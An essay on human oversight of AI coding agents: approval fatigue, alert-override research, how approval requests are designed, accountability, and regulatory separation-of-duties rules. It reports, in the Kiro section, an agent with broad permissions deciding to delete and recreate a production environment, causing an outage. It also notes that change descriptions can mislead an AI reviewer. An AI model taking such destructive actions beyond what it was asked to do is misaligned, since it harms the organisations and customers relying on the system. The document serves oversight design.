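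Other evidence on agents' requests is limited but points the same way. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), three of 16 users of AI agents said they read the prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that the user's review had contributed to 105. In 80 reports the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how often approval works.

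A long run of approvals is poor evidence that an agent no longer needs to ask. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. Before a team removes an approval requirement, someone should reread a sample of the approved requests.

### Repeated warnings in hospitals

Hospitals have dealt with this problem for decades. Their prescribing software warns clinicians about allergies, dangerous drug combinations and wrong doses, but clinicians can usually override the warnings. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 observational studies, in which clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts.

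Expert reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of those overrides appropriate, depending on the study. So when people approve nearly all of an agent's requests, the main problem may be the requests themselves.

Drug allergy alerts at an American hospital show how this happens. In *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026) reviewed the hospital's 101,492 alerts from 2023 and found that clinicians had overridden 98.9% of them. In 70% of cases the patient had already received the drug, and only 9.7% of alerts concerned the exact drug in the patient's allergy record. Masud and colleagues didn't judge each override, but it is worrying that clinicians overrode alerts for potentially life-threatening reactions almost as often, at 98.5%.

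Alert fatigue has two common explanations. People may get too many uninformative alerts at once, or they may respond less to an alert the more often they see it. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested both on three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder per visit. At that rate, three additional reminders would cut acceptance to about a third. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient.

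The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference, and acceptance of six newly introduced reminders didn't decline over time. These results favour the first explanation. But the study compared clinicians who happened to get more or fewer reminders, so other differences between them may have contributed.

### Warnings on computers

Experiments on security warnings give more support to the second explanation. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues scanned people's brains and tracked their eyes as they looked at warnings over a five-day working week. Attention fell during the week and recovered only partly overnight. In a three-week field experiment, people installing phone apps also became much less likely to heed permission warnings. Both declines were smaller when the warnings' appearance kept changing.

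In three experiments, *The Fog of Warnings* found that getting used to ordinary notifications also weakens people's response to security warnings, unless the two look different or require different actions. A team that uses the same chat channel and the same green button to announce finished tests and to request permission to delete databases is probably making the requests easier to miss.

Changing how a request looks helps only if repetition is the cause. Sending fewer needless requests should help whichever explanation is right, so it is the safer place to start.

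People heed some kinds of security warnings much more than others. Akhawe and Felt's *Alice in Warningland* examined how people responded to more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox in 2013. In the browsers' standard versions, users clicked through 7.2% to 23.2% of warnings about malicious software and 9.1% to 18.0% of warnings about fraudulent websites. They clicked through 70.2% of Chrome's warnings about a site's security certificate.

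Nearly all the warnings about malicious and fraudulent sites were correct, whereas certificate warnings often result from a harmless mistake by the site's owner. Accuracy can't fully explain the results, since Firefox users clicked through only 33.0% of certificate warnings. Firefox could remember an exception, while Chrome showed the same warning on every visit. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the view that people always click whatever lets them continue.

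### A thousand requests or fifty

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests in a month, ten of which would do harm. One team's reviewer checks them all and, tired by the volume, catches three of the harmful ones. Another team uses triggers to select 50 requests for review, including eight of the harmful ones, and its reviewer catches six. These figures are assumed, to illustrate the trade-off.

| | Reviewer sees all 1,000 | Reviewer sees 50 selected requests |
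|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests the reviewer sees | 10 | 8 |
| Harmful requests caught | 3 | 6 |
| Harmful requests that run | 7 | 4 |
| Harmful share of what the reviewer sees | 1 in 100 | About 1 in 6 |
| Reading time at two minutes each | 33 hours | 1 hour 40 minutes |

The second team stops twice as many harmful requests in a twentieth of the time, even though two of the ten never reach a person. This result depends on the reviewer paying closer attention to the shorter list. If the second reviewer caught only 30% of the harmful requests they saw, as the first did, they would catch two or three of the eight, and the shorter list would save time without improving safety. The result also depends on how many harmful requests the triggers select. A reviewer who catches three in four does better than the reviewer who sees everything only if the list includes more than four of the ten.

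Hospital data are mixed on whether a shorter or ranked list improves attention. *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* describes a comparison of two hospitals by Paterno and colleagues. Clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe alerts where the software ranked alerts by severity, and 34% where it didn't. A rate of exactly 100% suggests that clinicians may have been unable to override those alerts, in which case it is weak evidence about attention.

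At another teaching hospital, prescribers overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts that the software classed as very severe, according to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*. One combination of blood thinners accounted for almost half of the alerts, and the software searched too wide a period and didn't account for relevant facts about the patient. Labelling a request severe evidently isn't enough to make people heed it. A team should count how many requests each trigger produces and how many lead to a refusal or correction, then narrow the trigger that wastes the most time.

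The two harmful requests outside the list run without anyone seeing them. If either could delete the orders, the team is relying on deletion protection and narrow credentials to prevent it.

### What the request has to show

According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a prompt that reads only "Allow this action?" leaves the user guessing. Showing the command often helps little, because a command like "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever the file contains.

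Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much people's decisions improve when they see more information. Eighty volunteers acted as reviewers for an agent doing office work. In the paper's main example, the user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent asks to send a file that contains raw invoice rows. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks harmless. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of request and made 12 decisions, half of them on harmful requests.

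| What the request showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

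Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The last step only reorganised them, and its benefit is uncertain. After adjustment, the difference could be from about 20 percentage points fewer harmful approvals to four points more. Even with the best version, people approved nearly a quarter of the harmful requests. They would probably do worse at work, where far fewer than half the requests are harmful and nobody has just asked them to act as a reviewer.

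Better requests also take about twice as long to read as a short description. A team can manage that for 50 requests but hardly for 1,000. It can further reduce the number of requests by having the agent ask for one decision on a whole plan instead of one on each command, as some agent products already do. Terraform's saved plan suits this well because the approver can see all the changes together.

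### Ordinary tools for holding a step

Most teams can enforce these rules without special software for AI agents. Common deployment systems let a team define environments, such as "test" and "production", each with its own credentials and conditions. If production has required reviewers, an agent can prepare everything for a deployment, but the system won't run it or release the credentials until one of the reviewers approves.

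A waiting period holds the deployment for a fixed time, perhaps 30 minutes, and then lets it continue. Like the delay in Meta's RADAR, it gives people a chance to object but doesn't count as approval. It works best alongside a required reviewer, for instance to give a second colleague time to object.

Two-person approval suits steps that could destroy data or open access to it. It protects against one person's mistake and against an intruder who has taken over one account. The team has to check that its system waits for both people, since some systems continue as soon as anyone on the list approves. Neither approver should be the person who gave the agent the task. The second approver should read the plan before hearing the first approver's opinion of it.

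Temporary credentials, like those HashiCorp's paid service issues for each run, limit the effects of an approval. Approvals in coding agents can have much broader effects. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a choice between approving an action once and approving that type of action for the whole session. The second option reduces interruptions but also covers requests nobody has seen yet. For production infrastructure, each approval should cover only a single plan.

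### When waiting does harm

A strict rule can cause damage. Penn Medicine reports on a trial of an alert that made it very hard for clinicians to prescribe the blood thinner warfarin together with an antibiotic that interacts with it. With the alert, clinicians gave the desired response 57.2% of the time, compared with 13.5% in the control group. But the university's review board stopped the trial after six months because four patients had to wait too long for a drug they needed, though none of them came to harm from the delay.

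In an outage, the team can weigh the cost of waiting for approval against the losses an approver might prevent. Suppose the outage costs $1,000 a minute and an approver takes 15 minutes to reach, so waiting costs $15,000. Suppose also that there is a 2% chance the approver would stop a harmful repair. If the repair is a server restart that could cause at most $50,000 in further losses, asking would save an average of only $1,000, and the engineer should restart the server at once. If the repair would write an old backup over the live database and could lose $2 million worth of orders, asking would save an average of $40,000, and the engineer should wait. Nobody would know these figures exactly, but the comparison explains why a team might drop approval for reversible repairs and keep it for irreversible ones.

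Emergency access, which engineers often call "break glass", lets the engineer on duty take wider permissions without asking. The system immediately alerts colleagues, records every command, and revokes the permissions after a set time, such as an hour. On the next working day, someone else checks what the engineer changed, whether the emergency justified it, and whether the Terraform files match the result. If people use emergency access every week, the ordinary approval process is probably too slow, and the team should fix it before emergency access becomes normal.

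An agent shouldn't be able to give itself these permissions by declaring an emergency. It can still help by collecting the facts, preparing a repair and taking steps that a rule already allows, such as enlarging a disk. A tired, hurried engineer is more likely to accept a plausible explanation, as Grigorev did late in the evening, so the rule about irreversible steps must also apply at night.

### A request for the order database

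The disk change from the beginning shows what a good request might look like. Suppose the team hasn't yet adopted the 500-gigabyte rule, so the agent has to ask.

| Part of the request | Content |
|---|---|
| Decision | Apply the attached plan to production? |
| Resources affected | The order database only: storage grows from 100 to 200 gigabytes. 0 to add, 1 to change, 0 to destroy. No change to permissions. |
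| What cannot be undone | AWS cannot cancel the change once it starts or shrink the disk afterwards. The higher storage cost continues. |
| The agent's reason | The disk is 91% full and fills by about one gigabyte a day, so it will be full in about nine days. |
| The way back | Before the start, reject the request. Afterwards, move the orders to a new, smaller database. Reverting the file will not shrink the disk. |
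| Smaller alternative | Grow to 150 gigabytes, which would last about 59 days. |
| If nobody answers | Nothing runs. The request goes to the deputy tomorrow at 17:00, and the plan expires a day later. |

The deployment system should fill in the affected resources from the plan, so that the approver doesn't have to rely on the agent's description. The agent gives the reason, which the approver can check against the disk's monitoring chart. The approver might well choose the smaller alternative, since the team can enlarge the disk again later.

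If a colleague had added the encryption line to the same files, the agent could still give the nearly full disk as its reason. But the count would be "1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy", and the row on what cannot be undone would have to list the loss of every order in the database.

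## Who answers for a change

The person accountable for a change must explain it, repair any damage it does and bear the consequences. Suppose nobody had noticed the asterisk in the reporting tool's permission, and an intruder had used the tool to copy everything the shop stores. The coding agent caused the fault by writing the asterisk, and an engineer clicked "approve". The shop would probably have to compensate its customers, because legal liability for a leak usually falls on the company rather than on an employee. These facts don't determine who must find out what went wrong, correct the permission and explain the leak to customers.

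A team can decide in advance who answers for a change by naming someone, such as the engineer in charge of the reporting tool. That person may have neither caused the fault nor approved the change. An AI agent can't take this role. It can draft an explanation and even a repair, but it has no job, money or reputation to lose if the explanation is wrong.

### When accountability is fair

It is fair to hold someone accountable for approving a change only if they had the knowledge to judge it, the time to read it and the power to refuse it. Grigorev was right to call the deletion of the course platform his own fault, because he had all three when he let his agent destroy it. Many reviewers in large companies have less control.

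| What the approver lacked | Example | Who should answer instead |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The reviewer has never learned what an asterisk in a permission allows | Whoever assigned them to review permissions |
| Time | The reviewer has 30 changes to approve in an afternoon | Whoever set the workload |
| Power to refuse | A manager has promised the release for tonight, whatever the reviewer finds | The manager |

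A reviewer who approves a change without enough time to review it still shares accountability for it, because they could have left it waiting.

### Blame without control

After an accident, people often blame someone who had little control over it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the person blamed to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame, which protects the technology.

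Elish's first case is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators shut off pumps that were supplying cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generators, and operators inferred it from misleading readings. Managers had also kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with a clogged pipe.

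The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 followed a similar pattern. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots failed to recover from a stall, though they had enough altitude to do so. All 228 people on board died. News reports focused on the pilots' confusion. But two of the three pilots had spent most of their flying hours in aircraft where pilots mainly monitor the automation. Airbus also already knew about the icing problem but hadn't yet replaced the sensors on this plane.

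Operators don't always get the blame. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned, and investigators had worked on the case for months before the public heard of it. Elish infers that misplaced blame is most likely just after a highly publicised accident.

These are a few famous cases, so they don't show how often blame is misplaced. Elish also studies public perceptions rather than legal liability, and grants that holding people accountable is reasonable because machines cannot answer to society in the same way. Still, the argument fits code review well. After an outage, the approval record shows who approved the change and when, but not how many other changes were waiting for that reviewer.

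A common argument is that people take more care when they know they will have to answer for the result, and there is experimental support for this. *Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that people who had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias than others. The participants worked on simulated flight tasks, so the size of the effect in code review is unknown.

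Someone who expects to answer for a change will probably examine it more carefully, but this helps only if they have the time and knowledge to find any faults. If a reviewer has only five minutes for a 300-line change, naming them mostly determines who gets blamed if something goes wrong.

### The Kiro incident

In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, failed in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. The *Financial Times* reported the incident two months later, citing four people familiar with it. According to GeekWire, the newspaper's sources said the interruption lasted 13 hours and followed changes that engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make. Kiro determined that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment".

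The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* gives more of the newspaper's account. Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer using it, and nobody else had to approve the changes, although AWS normally requires a second person to do so. A senior AWS employee called this outage and another "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon published a rebuttal, and its spokespeople added details in comments to reporters. Together they deny less than the tone suggests.

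| The newspaper's claim | Amazon's response |
|---|---|
| AI caused the interruption | Denied. Amazon blames "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls. |
| Engineers were using Kiro | Not denied. Amazon called the involvement of AI tools "a coincidence". |
| Kiro deleted and recreated the environment | Not addressed in the rebuttal |
| The interruption lasted 13 hours | Amazon called it "brief" but gave no duration. |
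| Nobody else had to approve the changes | Not denied. Amazon added mandatory peer review for production access afterwards. |
| A second outage affected AWS | Denied. A spokesperson later told GeekWire that it happened elsewhere in Amazon. |

Amazon's explanation and the newspaper's account can both be true. Kiro could delete the environment only because its permissions were so broad, but those permissions would have done no harm that day if it had chosen another repair. Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have made the same mistake by hand.

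It is less clear whether a person would have done so. In Tech Brew's *A vibe check for AI coding*, Brent Ellis, an analyst at the research company Forrester, argues that human operators act with an understanding of the wider system, while an AI uses whatever it can reach to achieve its goal. Amazon told the *Financial Times* that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it published no figures.

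"User error" also doesn't specify which user made the error. Amazon told The Stack that the engineer was using a role "with broader permissions than expected". If a colleague set up that role, the engineer may not have known what Kiro could delete. Kiro asks for authorization by default, and Amazon hasn't explained whether someone turned those requests off or approved the deletion. Elish observes that "human error" generally refers to operators, not the people who designed the system.

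Amazon's remedy, a peer review rule, does address the system. A second person might well have questioned the deletion of a whole environment if they had seen the plan before it ran. But as The Stack notes, Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by agents. AWS published a detailed technical account of its DynamoDB failure but nothing comparable about this incident, so outsiders can't tell who had the knowledge and power to prevent the deletion.

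### The dispute over senior sign-off

In March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week. One, on 5 March, kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices for about six hours. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, planned to require senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) adds that an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in the incidents, but that the reference was removed before a meeting.

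Amazon said in a second public statement that AI-written code had caused none of the incidents, that AWS wasn't involved, and that engineers working with AI tools faced no new approval requirements. A spokesperson also told Rogelberg that junior and mid-level engineers do not need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes.

Amazon acknowledged one incident in which an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. It called the cause "unrelated to AI", which is hard to accept. The mistake originated in the old wiki, but the tool presented it as current advice and the engineer acted on it. Acting on it was an error of commission, as described in research on automation bias. Amazon also conceded that its systems had let the error have a broader impact than it should have.

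Amazon's denial of new approval requirements doesn't rule out tighter review in general. NDTV relays a *Business Insider* report, based on internal documents, about a 90-day "code safety reset" for roughly 335 critical retail systems. Under the reset, two people have to review each change, and engineers have to record it in an internal approval tool. These rules apply whether or not anyone used AI, so they don't contradict Amazon's statement. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports the reset alongside the company's denial of senior sign-off. Amazon most likely tightened review for its most important systems, but whether it ever adopted a separate rule for AI-assisted work remains disputed.

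According to internal documents cited by NDTV, Amazon lost 120,000 orders in an incident on 2 March, to which its AI assistant Q contributed. It lost 6.3 million in an outage on 5 March, which followed a change that somebody had deployed without the formal documentation and approval process. Adding another approver doesn't stop people from bypassing the process. To prevent that, the deployment system has to refuse any change without a recorded approval.

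### What senior sign-off could achieve

A senior engineer might know that a wiki page is out of date, or see at once that recreating an environment is a drastic way to fix a small problem. A junior engineer who has to explain the change to a senior one might also realize that they don't understand it. But seniority helps only if the engineer knows the particular system, and the outside approvers in Google Cloud's research lacked that knowledge.

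The main limit is time. Suppose a senior engineer has eight junior colleagues who each make ten AI-assisted changes a week. Reading 80 changes at 15 minutes each takes 20 hours, half the working week. At five minutes each it takes less than seven hours, but the engineer will understand much less of what they approve. They would then, as Elish describes, be answering for work they had no real chance to judge.

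PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* argues that sign-off adds work for a much smaller staff. Amazon cut roughly 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and 16,000 in January 2026. Roytburg reports that the October cuts fell mostly on middle managers, so the totals don't show how many experienced reviewers the company lost.

The label "AI-assisted" is also a poor trigger for extra review. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* reports that Amazon wants 80% of its developers to use AI at least once a week. If Amazon succeeds, the label could apply to most changes and would no longer single out the dangerous ones. Requiring extra review for AI-assisted changes would also give junior engineers a reason to hide their use of AI, since admitting it would mean a longer wait. A rule based on which system a change affects avoids both problems.

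### Ways of naming an owner

The simplest rule is that whoever merges a change owns it. The Claude Code team works this way, and GitHub's *Code review in the age of AI* also holds "the developer who hits 'Merge'" accountable. Everyone can see who that is, and the developer knows before merging that they will be responsible. The rule also suits GitHub, which sells Copilot, because it makes customers' developers responsible for Copilot's code.

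GitHub's article also says developers are responsible for any code they commit, even if an AI wrote it. If one engineer commits a change and another merges it, the change has two owners, and the team still has to decide who fixes it if it breaks at night. Nobody clicks "Merge" if a policy lets an agent's pull request merge automatically.

Code owners work better for sensitive parts of a system. The engineer who looks after the billing code has to approve every change to it, so the person who answers for the code also has the knowledge and power to refuse a change. Changes have to wait when that engineer is busy, and a team needs at least two owners for each part to cover holidays. Owners can also miss a fault between two parts, such as a permission in one file that becomes dangerous because of a network rule in another.

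A company can also name an owner for each agent, so that someone is responsible when changes merge automatically. The owner can answer for the agent's instructions, its credentials, the kinds of change it may merge and how quickly somebody can switch it off. They can't answer for every line if the agent makes 2,000 changes a day, the highest daily limit Meta sets for a runbook. If AWS had named such an owner for Kiro, that person could have been responsible for checking what Kiro could delete.

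Open-source projects have more difficulty holding someone responsible for a change, because a contributor may submit one and never return. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study by Hora and Robbes of the 1,000 most-starred repositories on GitHub, 118 of which had a policy on AI. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement and 51% required disclosure. Some projects also make the contributor responsible for understanding, checking and maintaining the code.

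A contributor's promise to take responsibility for a change is hard to enforce, since the maintainers can't make a stranger come back to fix a bug. In practice the maintainers are responsible for whatever they merge. Requiring a human to vouch for the change still helps, because before merging it the maintainers can ask that person questions and reject the change if the answers are poor.

### Who bears the cost of review

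An author can now produce a change in minutes, and the reviewer has to establish that it is safe. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners, and 77.8% of respondents reported more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. One objected to a change that "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour".

The researchers asked how willing people would be to accept a change that had passed its automated tests, without asking for further explanation.

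| Kind of change | Written by a person | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| Restructuring that should not alter behaviour | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

The drop is largest for restructuring. Tests often can't prove that restructuring leaves behaviour unchanged, so the reviewer depends on the author's understanding, and the author may not understand code that an AI wrote. The true effect of AI authorship is probably smaller than these figures, because the question about AI always came second and its wording put more emphasis on human explanation.

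Many respondents want to know who will answer for a change before they start reviewing it. When asked about entry criteria for AI-written pull requests, 41.8% said they look for evidence that a known person will maintain the code, and 32.2% said they look for an explicit statement of ownership. More respondents, 66.5%, said they require passing tests. The most common reason for putting off a review was a vague AI-generated description, which 64.9% cited.

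Rahman and colleagues use the term "reviewability debt" for the work left to a reviewer when a change looks finished but its purpose, scope, testing or ownership is unclear. They derived the idea from survey answers and didn't measure how many hours this work takes. The survey also drew heavily on visible open-source developers and recorded what people say they do, which may be more demanding than what they do on a busy day.

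The suggested remedies return the work to whoever wrote the change. A third of the 171 respondents who proposed a team rule wanted evidence suited to the type of change. For a database migration, that could mean a trial run and a rollback plan. An agent can prepare much of this evidence, but the person submitting the change should be able to explain it, because an agent can also write a convincing description of a change that nobody understands.

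Stricter entry rules may drive away newcomers. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of 294 repositories by Afroz and colleagues, in which the merge rate of one-time contributors fell about 18% below its expected level as AI-generated contributions grew. Most survey respondents preferred to leave newcomers a way to contribute. If they suspected a newcomer of submitting AI output and moving on, 55.6% would ask the person to show that they understood the change, and only 12.6% would close a pull request that seemed to be unedited AI output.

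### What formal rules require

Some organisations can't choose their own approval rules. The most common constraint is separation of duties, also called segregation of duties, which guards against fraud as well as mistakes. For example, an engineer who can both write and release a change to a payment program could send money to their own account.

In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify its financial reports and take responsibility for its internal controls. Management must also assess whether the controls over financial reporting work. The Act doesn't mention code review. Separation of duties comes from the control frameworks that companies use to comply, and auditors test whether a programmer could alter a financial system without anyone noticing. The widely used COSO framework allows alternative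 controls where separation isn't practical. Meta is therefore reading the Act cautiously when it keeps code covered by it out of RADAR.

PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, requires companies to review the software they write or commission for vulnerabilities before release. Version 4.0.1 allows manual review, automated review or both. If the review is manual, it must be done by someone other than the author who knows about secure coding, and management must approve the change before release. The standard counts a person as management if they are formally accountable for releases and are neither the author nor the reviewer, so a manually reviewed change involves three people. Separately, every change to a production system requires documented approval by authorized parties, testing, and a way to return to a secure state.

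The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA, unrelated to Google Cloud's research programme of the same name) requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to record, test, assess, approve and verify all changes to their computer systems. The detailed rules under the Act require the functions that approve changes to be independent of those that request and carry them out. Firms must also document, reassess and approve emergency changes after making them. The firm's management body bears ultimate responsibility for the risk, so the board can't pass all of that responsibility to the engineer who approved a change.

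The EU's AI Act comes closest to addressing the problems in this field. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This is close to the fairness condition above, although Article 26 doesn't mention time.

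These articles apply only to high-risk systems, and an ordinary coding or review agent usually isn't one. An AI system can be high-risk if it serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or an electricity supply. A company whose agent enlarges a web shop's disk has no duty under Article 14 to guard against automation bias, though it has the same practical reasons to do so.

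### An AI reviewer as the second party

An AI reviewer can always add a check, but it can replace the second person only where the rule's wording allows it. Even then, an auditor or supervisor may be stricter than the text requires.

| Rule | Can an AI reviewer be the second party? |
|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley controls | Perhaps as part of an alternative control, if the company can show that it works and the auditor accepts it |
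| PCI DSS, code review | Yes, as an automated review. No, as the reviewer in a manual one, who must be an individual. |
| PCI DSS, approval of production changes | Doubtful, because authorized parties must approve, and a company would have to justify authorizing software |
| EU financial rules | Not if the developers who make the change also control the reviewer, since the approving function must be independent |
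| AI Act, Article 14 | No, because the overseers must be people |

Independence is the hardest condition for an AI reviewer to meet. Suppose an engineer asks one agent to write a change and another to approve it. If the engineer can edit the reviewer's instructions or loosen the policy on what it may approve, one person still controls the whole process. The description of the change can also mislead the reviewer, and a dishonest engineer could exploit this. At a minimum, someone outside the team would have to control the reviewer's settings and record every change to them.

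Separation of duties requires a colleague to approve the change, because the engineer who started the agent also has to count as its author. Otherwise the engineer could ask the agent for a malicious change and then approve it, and the company would still appear to comply with a two-party rule.
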